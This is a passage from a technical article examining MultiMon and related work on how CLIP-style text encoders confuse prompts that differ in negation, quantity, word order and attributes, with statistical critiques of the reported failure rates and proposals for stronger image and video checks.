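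The two cutoffs are raw similarities, so they are specific to these encoders. *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses no reference model. It starts from image pairs with a CLIP similarity between 0.96 and 0.99, where the upper limit excludes near-copies, and people then pick out the pairs with obvious differences. Selection by hand works for a test of about a hundred images but not for millions of pairs.

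DINOv2 similarity is also an imperfect measure of which differences matter. Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, compared encoders on simple cat and dog photographs. At retrieving images of the same animal, CLIP scored 87.1, DINOv2 81.8 and the newer DINOv3 84.3. Their explanation is that two photographs of cats can differ in many other ways, and a general-purpose encoder should register those differences too. A low DINOv2 similarity may therefore reflect an irrelevant change of background or style, which is why *Eyes Wide Shut?* inspected the pairs by hand before writing questions about them.

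## Naming failure types and writing new test prompts

A developer can see from a list of scraped pairs that an encoder confuses a table with few cups and one with many, but not whether it would also confuse few and many apples. MultiMon therefore has two more stages, categorizing and generating. In the first, a language model reads the pairs and describes the types of failure they have in common. In the second, a language model writes new pairs from each description. The new pairs serve as test prompts and also test the description. If it is right, the encoder should give the two prompts in each new pair nearly identical embeddings too.

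### The two requests

The categorizing request asks the language model to memorize the 150 pairs. It states that an embedding model encodes the two sentences in each pair very similarly although they express different concepts, and asks for the general types of failure behind this. Each type should be specific enough that someone could reliably produce more examples of it. The language model should also name as many types as it can, stick to the examples, focus on visible differences and explain how each failure would affect generated images or videos.

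Because the answers vary, Tong and colleagues sent this request to each language model three times and merged the lists. They always got a list back, but that alone is not evidence that the failure types are real, because the request presupposes that some exist.

GPT-4 generalizes from specific scraped pairs to types of failure, such as errors with quantifiers. One pair was "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". GPT-4's more general description was that embedding models may not distinguish "few", "some" and "many", so a generated image may show the wrong number of objects.

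The team gave GPT-4 one such description per request and asked for 41 pairs of prompts that a model with this failure might encode similarly, even though the two prompts in each pair call for different images. They also encouraged variety in sentence structure and length. GPT-4 could write at most 41 pairs in one response, so the team asked twice in the same session and got 82 pairs per failure type. For quantifiers, the new pairs included "A bowl with many apples" and "A bowl with few apples".

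Some of the new pairs are poor tests. For example, GPT-4 wrote one prompt for a table with "several books" and another for a table with "a few books", but a picture of four books fits both.

### The failure types found in 2023

Using pairs from MS-COCO and SNLI, GPT-4 named 14 types, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 named 11 and GPT-3.5 named 8. Tong and colleagues rated each type by its success rate, the share of its new pairs with a CLIP similarity above 0.88:

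success rate = (new pairs with similarity above 0.88) / (all new pairs)

The table gives the results for six of GPT-4's types, with GPT-4 also writing the new pairs.

| Type | What the encoder supposedly confuses | Mean CLIP similarity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Sentences with and without a negation | 0.952 | 100% |
| Quantifiers | "Few", "some" and "many" | 0.950 | 98.7% |
| Swapped roles | Who does what to whom | 0.928 | 91.5% |
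| Numbers | How many people or objects there are | 0.906 | 72.0% |
| Attributes | Colour, size and other descriptors | 0.823 | 35.3% |
| Homonyms | Different meanings of the same word | 0.758 | 1.2% |

The other eight types were past, present and future (96.2%), presence and absence (91.5%), spatial relations (89.6%), subtle differences (86.6%), near-synonyms (65.9%), intensity (62.5%), a person's identity, such as gender or age (62.2%), and actions or states (41.5%). According to the paper's text, 12 of the 14 types reached 50% or more, but its results table shows only 11. The average is 71%, so roughly 800 of the about 1,150 new pairs passed the cutoff.

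With 82 pairs, a rate near 70% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so small differences between these rates mean little. Some rates also depend heavily on the cutoff. The near-synonym pairs had a mean similarity of 0.887 and a standard deviation of 0.056, so many of them lie close to the cutoff of 0.88. The negation rate depends much less on the cutoff, because those pairs had a mean of 0.952 and a standard deviation of only 0.019.

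Some of the 14 types overlap. "A sky without clouds" could illustrate either negation or absence, and quantifiers and numbers both concern amounts. The counts for the three language models are only roughly comparable, because the paper groups quite different descriptions under the same label. For example, it lists Claude's description of trouble with metaphorical and abstract language under "homonyms".

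### How the description and the writer affect the rate

All three language models named five of the types. When GPT-4 wrote the new pairs from each model's descriptions of these five, the average success rate was 80.2% for GPT-4's descriptions, 83.3% for Claude's and 69.5% for GPT-3.5's. The rates for individual types varied more. Claude's description of the quantifier failure, which also mentions singular and plural nouns, led to a rate of 43.9%, less than half the rate for GPT-4's description.

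The choice of writer could matter even more. Tong and colleagues gave seven of GPT-4's descriptions to all three language models and had each of them write pairs:

| GPT-4's description of | Pairs by GPT-4 | Pairs by Claude | Pairs by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Past, present and future | 96.2% | 97.0% | 4.2% |
| Quantifiers | 98.7% | 65.8% | 0.0% |
| Presence and absence | 91.5% | 90.2% | 11.4% |
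| Swapped roles | 91.5% | 100% | 76.4% |
| Subtle differences | 86.6% | 100% | 80.3% |
| Homonyms | 1.2% | 51.1% | 0.0% |

Nearly all of GPT-4's pairs for quantifiers passed, so CLIP doesn't reliably separate "few" from "many". GPT-3.5's success rate was 0.0%, probably because the sentences in its pairs also differed in other ways. A low success rate can therefore result from a vague description or a model that writes poor pairs, so GPT-4's 1.2% for homonyms doesn't show that CLIP handles them well.

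A program can write the pairs instead. *Auto-Comp* (2026) generates captions with a fixed structure and then swaps attributes such as colours between the objects, so the true and false captions have the same length and differ only in the swapped words. It argues that a language model may accidentally change the sentence structure. But with a program, someone has to think of the type of failure first and express it as a rule, which is easy for swapped colours but hard for "subtle differences".

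### Whether the scraped pairs are necessary

GPT-4 might have repeated descriptions of CLIP's weaknesses from its training data. To test this, Tong and colleagues removed the scraped pairs from the categorizing request. GPT-4 then produced only two of the 14 types, homonyms and subtle differences, which had success rates of 4.9% and 53.7% (29.3% on average).

The 12 types that GPT-4 didn't name are the strongest part of this result. The evidence that the pairs improve the descriptions is more mixed. The rate for subtle differences was 86.6% with the pairs and 53.7% without them, but the rate for homonyms was low either way. Since GPT-4 named homonyms even without the pairs, it may also have added that type from general knowledge in the main experiment, despite the instruction to stick to the examples.

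The result probably wouldn't hold for a current language model. Many papers on CLIP's trouble with negation, counting and word order have appeared since, and the MultiMon paper includes all 14 descriptions. A model trained on this literature could probably list most of them without the scraped pairs. The pairs should still help with a new encoder, or with a weakness that nobody has described yet.

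### Steering towards one subject

A tester interested in one application can filter the scraped pairs or steer the writing of new ones. Tong and colleagues filtered for self-driving and found five types of failure, which had an average success rate of 87.5%. GPT-3.5 judged the difference between the two prompts relevant to self-driving in 98.5% of the new pairs. But GPT-3.5 had also done the filtering, so this rate isn't an independent check.

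Steering the generating stage is simpler. The tester keeps the 14 original descriptions and adds one sentence to the request, asking for examples about the chosen subject. For self-driving, 74.6% of the new pairs passed the similarity cutoff and 95.0% were relevant. For Pokémon Go, a mobile game released after both corpora, the figures were 66.9% and 82.5%. One Pokémon Go pair contrasts "Team Mystic dominating a Pokémon Go gym" with the same phrase plus the word "not".

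Success rates for individual types changed a lot with steering, which these averages don't show. The rate for attributes was 35.3% without steering, 51.2% for self-driving and 92.0% for Pokémon Go, while the rate for near-synonyms fell from 65.9% without steering to 17.0% for self-driving and 46.3% for Pokémon Go. A rate measured on everyday scenes is therefore a poor guide to how often the encoder confuses prompts in a particular application. Some types also fit a subject poorly. For Pokémon Go, only 48.7% of the pairs with swapped roles and 34.2% of the pairs with homonyms were relevant.

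### What the success rate measures

MultiMon scores each new pair with the encoder under test. A high success rate shows that a language model can use the description to write many pairs to which the encoder gives similar embeddings, but it doesn't show that any image is wrong.

The score also does not measure whether the two prompts differ in meaning. If a language model ignored the description and wrote only paraphrases, the success rate would probably be close to 100%. This is a particular concern for near-synonyms, since many of those pairs may describe the same picture.

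Shared wording further complicates the score, because sentences with nearly the same words tend to have similar embeddings. To illustrate a confusion between quantifiers, for example, a language model will usually change only one word. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) reports how far such edits move the vector for the closing marker in CLIP's last layer. The average similarity was 0.943 after changing a colour (2,400 cases) and 0.992 after flipping a relation (1,491 cases). These vectors come from before CLIP's final projection, so the 0.88 cutoff doesn't strictly apply to them, but both averages are far above it.

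To separate wording from meaning, *Perceptual Reality Transformer* (2025) counts how often an encoder places a sentence closer to a faithful paraphrase than to an alternative with a different meaning. CLIP's text encoder did badly on several types of alternative that changed only a few words, but it was right 89.6% of the time when the alternative expressed a negation in new wording. Its similarity scores seem to depend on both wording and meaning, with wording often mattering more when the edit is short.

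Other encoders have the same tendency. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) reports that an ordinary text-embedding model gave a similarity of 0.96 between an instruction to withhold a study drug and one to administer it. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested embedding models built from large language models, including the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding. These models did best when the main object of a description changed and did poorly when only an attribute or a relation changed.

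Two prompts that share most of their wording still reveal a failure if the word that differs changes the required picture but barely moves the embedding, which is the problem MultiMon is designed to find. But the success rate alone can't show that quantifiers are a special weakness. A tester could compare them with pairs that change one noun, such as "a bowl with many apples" and "a bowl with many pears". If those pairs passed 0.88 almost as often, the rate would mostly reflect how short the edit is.

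For negation, the multiple-choice test by Alhamoud and colleagues gives good evidence that doesn't rely on similarity between prompts. They built the questions from objects known to be present in or absent from a picture, so the correct answers are known. They put the objects into simple sentence templates and had the language model Llama 3.1 rephrase the results. On MS-COCO images, the best of the CLIP models they compared was right 39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Two encoders trained on medical images lost 15.8 and 33.2 percentage points of accuracy when questions about chest X-rays included negation.

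### Captions written to mislead an encoder

Later researchers have added the missing check on meaning. *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?* (Ahn, Yun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called Multimodal Adversarial Compositionality, in which a language model rewrites the caption of an existing image, video or sound recording. The model tries to write a false caption that the encoder places closer to the original item than the true caption. In one example, CLIP gives a picture of a baby on a bed a higher score with "a bed is sitting on a baby" than with the correct caption.

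A rewritten caption counts as a success only if it meets four conditions:

1. The encoder gives it a higher similarity to the image, video or recording than the original caption.
2. Three separate language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another agree that it doesn't follow from the original.
3. The number of changed words is less than half the average caption length in the dataset.
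4. The caption obeys the instructions, which include a ban on simple negation.

The table shows the results for an open version of CLIP on MS-COCO images and for LanguageBind on short videos. LanguageBind is an encoder that places text and several other media in one space. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, wrote the captions. In the rows with four attempts, a success means that at least one of the four captions meets all the conditions.

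| Method | Images: condition 1 only | Images: all four | Videos: condition 1 only | Videos: all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 28.5% | 6.9% | 32.2% | 7.7% |
| Four attempts | 37.3% | 19.2% | 42.4% | 24.8% |
| Four attempts after further training | 47.9% | 42.1% | 53.5% | 45.6% |

With one attempt, only about a quarter of the captions that misled the encoder met the other conditions. For video, the second of those three conditions, the check on meaning, was the hardest to meet. Only 40.8% of the new captions passed it, even though the request asked for a contradiction. An instruction to change the meaning therefore does not ensure that it changes, and counting only the encoder's response can greatly overstate the number of real failures. These figures don't show how many of MultiMon's successes were paraphrases, because its pairs came from a different language model and a different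 request.

The researchers trained the language model further on its own successes. It wrote 64 candidates for each caption in a training set, and they kept those that met all four conditions. From these they chose a varied selection, because a model trained only to succeed tends to repeat a few approaches. This training made more difference than switching to a larger model. With one attempt on video, GPT-4o reached 14.4% and Llama 7.7%, but Llama reached 24.8% with four attempts and no further training.

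The same captions often mislead other encoders. Among captions selected for their effect on CLIP, 29.4% also met all the conditions for SigLIP, a newer image-and-text encoder from Google, and 25.4% did so for the version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues had trained on captions with swapped words. When Ahn and colleagues selected captions for that version directly, the rate was 40.8%, almost the same as for ordinary CLIP. The extra training evidently did not make it much more robust to other kinds of changes.

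The check on meaning also has a weakness, because a sentence can fail to follow from another without contradicting it. In one successful example, the original caption has a baby reaching for the keys of a laptop and the new one has the baby accidentally typing an email, but one picture could suit both. The problem seems limited in practice. Five people judged whether the captions in each of 50 pairs contradicted each other, and the automatic check matched their judgments with an F1 score (a combined measure of false positives and false negatives) above 0.9.

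These experiments compare captions with existing images and videos instead of generating new ones, so they don't measure how often a system would depict a prompt incorrectly. They also find individual failures without naming failure types. When Ahn and colleagues told the language model what kind of edit to make, such as replacing an object or swapping two attributes, it succeeded less often than when it could choose the kind of edit itself. MultiMon restricts the model in this way to get descriptions that a developer can read, but it could still check the meaning of its new pairs.

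## Checking flagged prompts against generated images and videos

Someone still has to generate images or videos for a sample of the newly written prompt pairs and check the results, because the pairs' similarity scores don't show what a generator will do with them.

Settings applied after the text encoder has run can substantially change how often a video system fails. Many diffusion systems have a setting called the guidance scale, which multiplies the prompt's influence at each denoising step. Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures*, raised it on two open video models, using 400 prompts for unusual scenes such as a snowy beach. The failure rate fell from 47% to 30% on Mochi but rose from 52% to 72% on CogVideoX. The embeddings were the same at both settings, so comparing them could not have predicted either change.

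Kang and Zwicker also tested whether distances between embeddings predict failures. They paired each prompt with a simpler version that lacked the difficult part, such as a sandcastle that a wave washes flat with a sandcastle on a beach. Given one prompt that had failed and one that had succeeded, the distance in the model's own text encoder identified the failure only 44% to 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, both for unusual scenes and for events late in a clip. The result doesn't refute MultiMon, because pairing a prompt with its simpler version is different from pairing two prompts that contradict each other, but it is a good reason not to use similarity to predict failure.

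### The labelling study of 2023

Tong and colleagues generated images for 100 pairs of prompts written by MultiMon and 100 baseline pairs, which were meant to show whether image generators fail on any unusual prompt. They built the baseline by replacing the most suspicious caption pairs with random pairs from MS-COCO and leaving MultiMon's other two stages unchanged. One baseline pair was "A woman painting a beautiful landscape" and "A beautiful landscape painting on a wall".

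For each pair, the team picked one of four systems at random (Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 or XL, or Midjourney 5.1) and generated one image per prompt. Two of the researchers labelled all 400 images without knowing which pairs came from the baseline. They saw one image at a time with both prompts of its pair, and chose the first prompt, the second or neither. They also judged whether the two prompts would produce visually identical images. A pair counted as a downstream failure if at least one of its images was labelled with the wrong prompt or "neither".

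| | MultiMon | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with at least one wrong image | 80% | 20.5% |
| Approximate 95% interval | 71% to 87% | 13% to 29% |
| Wrong images, if errors are independent | 55% | 11% |

The last two rows are calculated from the first. The 20.5% rate is probably an average of both sets of labels, because the researchers added the two sets together and 100 pairs with one verdict each would give a whole-number percentage. They don't report how often the two sets agreed. The intervals assume 100 pairs per group, since a second labeller reduces labelling errors but adds no new pairs. They also treat the pairs as independent, but pairs written from the same description resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

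Even so, the gap is far too large to be chance. MultiMon clearly found prompts that these systems handled badly.

### What the 80% means

Each pair has two chances to fail, so the share of wrong images is lower than 80%. If each image is wrong with probability q, independently of the other, then

1 − (1 − q)² = 0.80, so q = 1 − √0.20 ≈ 0.55

The errors in the two images of a pair are probably not independent. A system that draws many apples whether the prompt asks for "many" or "few" gets exactly one image wrong in each pair. If all the failures were like this, only 40% of the images would be wrong, compared with 80% if both images were wrong in every failing pair.

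If two prompts have equal embeddings, both pictures are right at most one time in four, so at least 75% of such pairs should fail. The 80% failure rate fits this bound, but a mixture of pairs that the system handles perfectly and pairs that it always draws the same way could also produce it.

The labelling question was easier for the baseline pairs. An image of a woman painting passes if it matches its own prompt better than a prompt about a painting on a wall, even if several details are wrong. With "many apples" and "few apples", the choice depends on the one detail that the system is likely to miss. So the 20.5% is not an error rate for ordinary prompts, and some of the gap probably comes from how much the baseline prompts differ from each other. A stricter baseline would use pairs that also differ by only a word or two but that CLIP separates well.

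About 9% of MultiMon's pairs were judged visually identical. A labeller who guesses between two such prompts gets both images right a quarter of the time, so about 75% of these pairs would count as failures even if the system generated both images correctly. The paper doesn't say how it counted them. They don't explain the failure rate, though, because the rate among the remaining pairs was 78% (71 of 91) if all nine or so counted as failures and 88% (80 of 91) if none did.

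The labelling study is too small to rank the four systems. Each received about 25 of MultiMon's pairs, and a system that failed on 20 of 25 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 61% to 91% for its failure rate. The paper also doesn't report a separate failure rate for each system. It lists DALL-E among the systems it assesses, but DALL-E appears only in selected examples, not in the labelling study.

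### How the 0.88 threshold was chosen

Tong and colleagues used the same labels to choose the cutoff for calculating MultiMon's success rates. They plotted the failure rate against CLIP similarity, found that it rose fairly steadily, and set the cutoff at 0.88, where the rate jumped.

The paper is inconsistent about the failure rate at the jump. The main text says that 65% of pairs there are failures, while the appendix says that over 65% of the individual examples in such pairs are. If errors are independent, a 65% failure rate for pairs means that about 41% of images are wrong, but a 65% rate for images means that about 88% of pairs fail.

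The jump may be partly due to chance. Dividing 200 pairs among many narrow ranges of similarity leaves few in each. If one range contained 14 pairs and nine failed, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would run from about 39% to 84%, so neighbouring ranges could easily differ by 20 points by chance. If the plot combines MultiMon's pairs with the baseline's, some of the rise may also reflect differences between the two sets rather than similarity.

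Nobody tested the threshold on new pairs. It would have been better to choose it using half of the labelled pairs and measure the failure rate above it in the other half.

### Designing a stronger check

A tester should choose the sample at random before seeing any outputs, with a fixed number of pairs from each failure type. The mix of types affects the overall failure rate because some types fail far more often than others. Kang and Zwicker divided their prompts into 24 categories, and the failure rates ranged from 0% to 100%. An overall rate is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how many pairs of each type were in the sample.

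One output per prompt is enough to roughly estimate the overall failure rate, but not to judge a particular prompt. When Kang and Zwicker generated three clips per prompt from random starting points, all three got the same label for only 72% to 75% of negation prompts and 60% to 64% of prompts with late events. Among prompts that failed once, 25% to 33% succeeded on another try, depending on the type of prompt.

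Whether to spend a fixed budget on more prompts or more outputs depends on the goal. For n prompts with k outputs each, the standard error of the overall failure rate p is approximately

√( p(1 − p) · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k] / n )

where ρ is the correlation between two outputs from the same prompt. Kang and Zwicker's agreement scores suggest a value of about 0.5 for late events. If half of all outputs fail, 300 prompts with one clip each give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and 100 prompts with three clips each give about 8. More prompts are better for estimating the overall rate, while repeated outputs show which prompts fail reliably.

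Counting a pair of prompts as a failure whenever any image is wrong inflates the failure rate when the tester generates several images per prompt. If 10% of images are wrong at random, 19% of pairs fail with one image per prompt and 47% fail with three. The average error rate for each prompt doesn't have this problem.

It also helps to measure whether changing the prompt changes the picture. Let d be the difference between two shares:

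d = P(shows scene 1 | prompt 1) − P(shows scene 1 | prompt 2)

Suppose one system draws many apples 90% of the time and few apples 10% of the time, whichever prompt it gets. Another draws the right number 60% of the time and an empty table the rest of the time. Both have high error rates, but only the first fails to distinguish the prompts, so d is 0 for the first and 0.6 for the second. If a system lets the user set the starting noise, using the same noise for both prompts makes the comparison more precise.

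The labellers should not know which pairs the scan flagged, and the control pairs should be similar to the flagged ones in length, subject and number of changed words. If labellers are asked about each picture separately, for example how many apples it shows, they don't have to choose between two prompts that may fit it equally well.

### Why different products fail on the same prompt

Products that share a text encoder all work with the same small difference between two prompts' embeddings, however good their images look. In Tong and colleagues' examples, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 2.1, Midjourney 5.1 and DALL-E all generated wrong images for "a shelf with few books" and "a cat lying outside a box". The researchers relate this to algorithmic monoculture, where systems that share components or training data make the same errors.

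So switching to another product may not help the user. Developers can't quickly fix the problem by replacing the encoder either, because the generator was trained on the old encoder's embeddings and would usually need retraining.

The labelling study sent each pair to only one system, so it doesn't measure how often systems share failures. Measuring this requires running the same prompts on every system, as Kang and Zwicker did with three video models. Mochi failed on 36.5% of the negation prompts and HunyuanVideo on 44.2%. If the failures were unrelated, both models would fail on about 16% of the prompts. The reported correlation of 0.50 implies that both failed on about 28%. For unusual scenes, the correlations between models were only 0.16 to 0.26.

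Shared failures alone don't prove that a shared encoder is responsible. Some prompts may be hard for every system, or the systems' training videos may all lack the same scenes. Many of MultiMon's prompts also failed on DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3, which don't use CLIP. A convincing test would check whether systems with the same encoder fail on the same prompts more often than systems with different encoders do.

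### The video and 3D examples

Tong and colleagues give only selected examples for video and 3D. Besides the spinning turbine, they show a VideoFusion clip for "a car stops for red light" in which a car in the background doesn't stop. Shap-E, a system that makes 3D objects from text, put eight chairs around a table when the prompt specified four, and produced a stop sign instead of a yield sign.

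These examples show that such errors occur in video and 3D, but the paper gives no failure rate for either. It doesn't say how many pairs the team tried, and it has no baseline for either medium. The 80% applies only to still images.

### Measuring a failure rate for video

Existing video benchmarks contain suitable prompts. *VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether actions happen in the requested order and whether objects change colour, size or position as the prompt describes. For a river that should turn from blue to brown, a vision-language model checks whether the river is mostly blue at the start, whether it is mostly brown at the end and whether the colour changes.

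Reversing such a prompt produces a pair that is well suited to this check. "A river turns from blue to brown" and "a river turns from brown to blue" use the same words but require opposite clips, and the same questions work for both. A check could proceed as follows:

1. Reverse several hundred prompts about changes, movements and the order of two actions.
2. Compare each pair in the text encoder of an open video model, and sample 50 pairs from the most similar and 50 from the least similar.
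3. Generate three clips per prompt, using the same three starting points for both prompts in a pair.
4. Have people who don't know the prompt or the group watch each full clip and answer the fixed questions.
5. Compare the error rates and d between the two groups.

This check takes 600 clips. If the correlation between clips is about 0.5, the margin of error for each group's failure rate is about 8 percentage points. Because every pair consists of a prompt and its reversal, a difference between the groups can't simply reflect how many words changed. If the two groups fail equally often, embedding similarity isn't useful for finding this type of error in that model.

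The two prompts must be mutually exclusive. Kang and Zwicker compared "a highway at sunset with no vehicles" with "a highway at sunset", but an empty road satisfies both. "A highway full of vehicles" would be a better partner for the first prompt. The outcome should also be clearly visible. Two automated labelling methods, compared on 201 clips, agreed 75% of the time overall. They agreed perfectly on whether a forbidden object was present, but less often on matters of degree, such as whether something looked "not aggressive".

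Recent benchmark results suggest that there are many failures to find. *CAPE-T2V* (Jia, Hua and Zhang, 2026) tested the open models Wan2.2 and LTX-2.3 with the user's original prompt and with a version expanded by each model's official rewriting program. The first four rows below come from T2V-CompBench, which has 200 prompts per category. The last row comes from StoryEval and gives the share of requested events that the clips completed.

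| Score out of 100 | Wan2.2, original prompt | Wan2.2, rewritten | LTX-2.3, original prompt | LTX-2.3, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that change during the clip | 13.3 | 9.0 | 10.9 | 20.8 |
| Which object moves which way | 30.4 | 31.8 | 27.0 | 34.9 |
| Who performs which action | 77.1 | 81.3 | 52.0 | 76.1 |
| Number of objects | 54.4 | 60.2 | 28.1 | 47.4 |
| Several events in sequence | 45.9 | 47.5 | 29.1 | 53.7 |

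Scores were lowest for changing attributes. The two models scored only 31 and 29, even with further training and a better rewriting program. A tester should therefore expect many errors among the control pairs too, so comparing the two groups is more informative than looking at either group's failure rate alone.

If a system rewrites prompts, its encoder receives the expanded text instead of the user's original prompt. Rewriting can add words that separate two prompts, or drop the detail that distinguished them. The tester should turn rewriting off or compare the embeddings of the rewritten prompts.

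Commercial systems also have trouble with complicated requests. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), the developer's own report, gives its model 3.71 on prompts that combine several instructions, compared with 3.14 for Kling 3.0, 2.40 for Veo 3.1 and 2.14 for Sora 2 Pro. Because the developer ranks its own model first, the low scores for several competitors are less persuasive than an outside test would be. In *SeqBench* (2025), the best of eight earlier video models averaged 0.775 for visual quality but only 0.252 for the coherence of a sequence of actions. A clip can look good and still show the actions in the wrong order, so labellers have to check the sequence separately.

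The prompts in these benchmarks were not chosen by embedding similarity, so the scores show that the errors are common but not that MultiMon would find them.

### Repeating the test on current systems

No one appears to have published a rerun of MultiMon's prompts on image or video systems from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent evidence for images comes from different prompts. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) reports nine counting errors and seven errors in spatial relations across 48 prompts for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. These were that model's most common failures to deliver something the prompt requested. Both problems are on MultiMon's 2023 list, but the test doesn't show whether the text encoder caused them.

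Tong and colleagues list 27 single prompts from their figures, but these are a poor sample because the team chose many of them to illustrate failures. The appendix also prints 45 full pairs, five for each of nine failure types. Rerunning these 90 prompts would cost only about $31 for ten images each with Nano Banana 2.1, or about $76 for three clips each with Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. These pairs are also examples, so estimating a failure rate for MultiMon as a whole would require a new random sample and a new baseline.

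## When near-identical embeddings still give different pictures

With only one image per prompt, a false alarm looks the same as a lucky draw. Luck alone could explain all 20 of the MultiMon pairs for which both images were right in the labelling study by Tong and colleagues. Repeated runs settle the question. If two prompts have identical embeddings and no picture suits both, the chance that both pictures are right in all of k independent runs is at most

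(1/4)ᵏ

For five runs, that is about one in 1,000. The system can almost certainly distinguish a pair that passes five times, so the generator must be using a difference that barely affects the similarity score.

### How a small difference can be enough

*On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) gives a short example. The vectors (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.989, yet their numbers are in opposite order. The sign of a linear readout, a weighted sum of a vector's numbers, distinguishes them. Subtracting the first number from the third gives 2 for the first vector and −2 for the second.

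The same works for any two different vectors of length 1. If a and b have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14. Let w be the direction from b to a, scaled to length 1:

w = (a − b) / ‖a − b‖

Then w · a = (1 − 0.99) / 0.14 ≈ 0.07, and w · b ≈ −0.07. Later layers can multiply these numbers by 100 to get 7 and −7. In cross-attention, the keys and values are linear functions of the token embeddings, so a generator can learn to compute dot products like these as its first step.

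A readout for one pair is of little use, though. To draw quantifiers correctly, the generator needs a direction that separates "few" from "many" for cups, apples and books alike. Suppose the average "few" prompt and the average "many" prompt lie a distance g apart along w, and the prompts in each group vary around their average with a standard deviation of σ. If the variation follows a bell curve, a cutoff halfway between the averages sorts this share of prompts correctly:

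Φ(g / 2σ)

Here Φ(z) is the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. With g = 0.14, the readout is right more than 99.9% of the time when σ = 0.02, but only 76% of the time when σ = 0.1. If the two prompts in a pair differ only along w, their similarity is about 0.99 in both cases, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

### Probing CLIP's embeddings

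A linear probe is a linear readout that researchers train on an encoder's embeddings without changing the encoder. Koishigarina and colleagues used one probe per object to show that CLIP's caption embeddings record which attribute, such as colour, belongs to which object. The probes were at least 99% accurate, but how impressive that is depends on what it is compared with.

On two of the three datasets, the probes chose among eight attributes, so guessing would give about 12%. A better comparison is 50%, the score for an embedding that records both colours but not which object has which. Even 50% may be too low, because probes still reached 85% on text embeddings from an encoder the researchers trained only to recognize which attributes a caption mentions. An encoder evidently keeps some information about word order without being trained to. CLIP's result is still clearly better than this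 control, but the margin is 15 points, compared with 88 over guessing.

The probes' accuracy also stayed above 80% on captions with more objects. The captions were synthetic and simple, and the experiments don't cover negation or counting.

CLIP's matching misses information that its embeddings contain, because the text and image encoders record it in largely different directions. Koishigarina and colleagues compared the directions that probes use in text embeddings with those they use in image embeddings, and found a cosine similarity of only 0.09 to 0.20. They then learned a single matrix that transforms the text embeddings before they are compared with the image embeddings. With both encoders frozen, this raised accuracy at choosing between the true and swapped captions from 50–58% to 94–97%.

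*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that no embedding space scored by cosine similarity can represent the basic content of images and also attribute binding, spatial relations or negation. Its proof requires the embedding of a two-object picture to be as close as possible to both objects and as far as possible from all others. Correct matching does not require this much, and the learned matrix shows that one vector per caption and one per image can match attributes to objects quite well.

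### Two models with the same image encoder

Li and colleagues made a similar comparison for images. LLaVA-1.5, a language model that accepts images, uses a frozen CLIP image encoder. The researchers gave both models pairs of photographs that differed only in where an object was, such as a dog to the left or right of a table. CLIP's embeddings of the left/right pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.995. A model had to choose the correct caption for both photographs in a pair to score, so guessing would give 25%.

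CLIP got 1.9% of the pairs right. It was right on 49% of the individual photographs, so it nearly always chose the same caption for both photographs in a pair. LLaVA-1.5 got 93.2% of the pairs right in the revised version of the paper and 98.1% in the first version. After further training on LLaVA's data, with the image encoder still frozen, CLIP scored close to chance in a related test with four captions, so better training data probably doesn't explain the gap.

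However, the two models don't use the same output of the encoder. CLIP compares the caption with a single summary vector for the whole image, and the 0.995 is the similarity between those summary vectors. LLaVA-1.5 receives a separate vector for each small patch of the image. When Li and colleagues retrained LLaVA with only the summary vector, it got 8.7% of the pairs right, compared with 68.9% for a version retrained the same way with all the patches. Most of LLaVA's advantage therefore depends on information outside the nearly identical summary vectors.

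Another experiment shows that giving the model a question also matters. The researchers turned LLaVA-1.5 into a model that compares single vectors, as CLIP does. It was correct on 95.1% of the left/right pairs when it received a question along with the image, and on none when it received only the image. With a question, the model can select the relevant details from the image patches before it compresses them into one vector.

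These results concern image encoders, so they are only indirect evidence about prompts. A text encoder's token embeddings correspond roughly to the image patches, and its pooled embedding to the summary vector. If the comparison holds, high similarity between pooled embeddings is a much weaker warning for a generator that uses token embeddings than for one that depends on the pooled embedding. But more detailed input doesn't guarantee success. LLaVA-1.5 receives patch embeddings and still did no better than guessing on the CLIP-blind image pairs from *Eyes Wide Shut?*.

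### Reconstructing captions from one vector

The best evidence that pooled embeddings lose information comes from Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*. They trained a language model, T5, to reconstruct captions from their pooled embeddings alone. They used about three million web captions for training and tested the model on 18,100 new prompts, many of them unusual, such as "a crab lifting a rhino".

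The language model reproduced 28.5% of the prompts exactly from CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings, which have 768 numbers each. It reproduced 41.6% from embeddings of the same size made by SBERT, a sentence encoder trained only on text. To check that the task was possible, the researchers also trained an encoder specifically for reconstruction. Its 1,024-number embeddings led to 92.9% exact matches, so one vector can hold nearly everything in these prompts. These averages exclude prompts with numbers or negation, which the researchers tested separately. The table shows results for several types of prompt.

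| Example of the type | Exact matches from CLIP ViT-L/14 | Exact matches from SBERT |
|---|---|---|
| "an orange cat" | 81.8% | 91.8% |
| "a cat chasing a dog" | 37.2% | 48.8% |
| "an orange cat and a brown dog" | 23.6% | 32.8% |
| "a cat to the left of a dog" | 17.8% | 44.8% |
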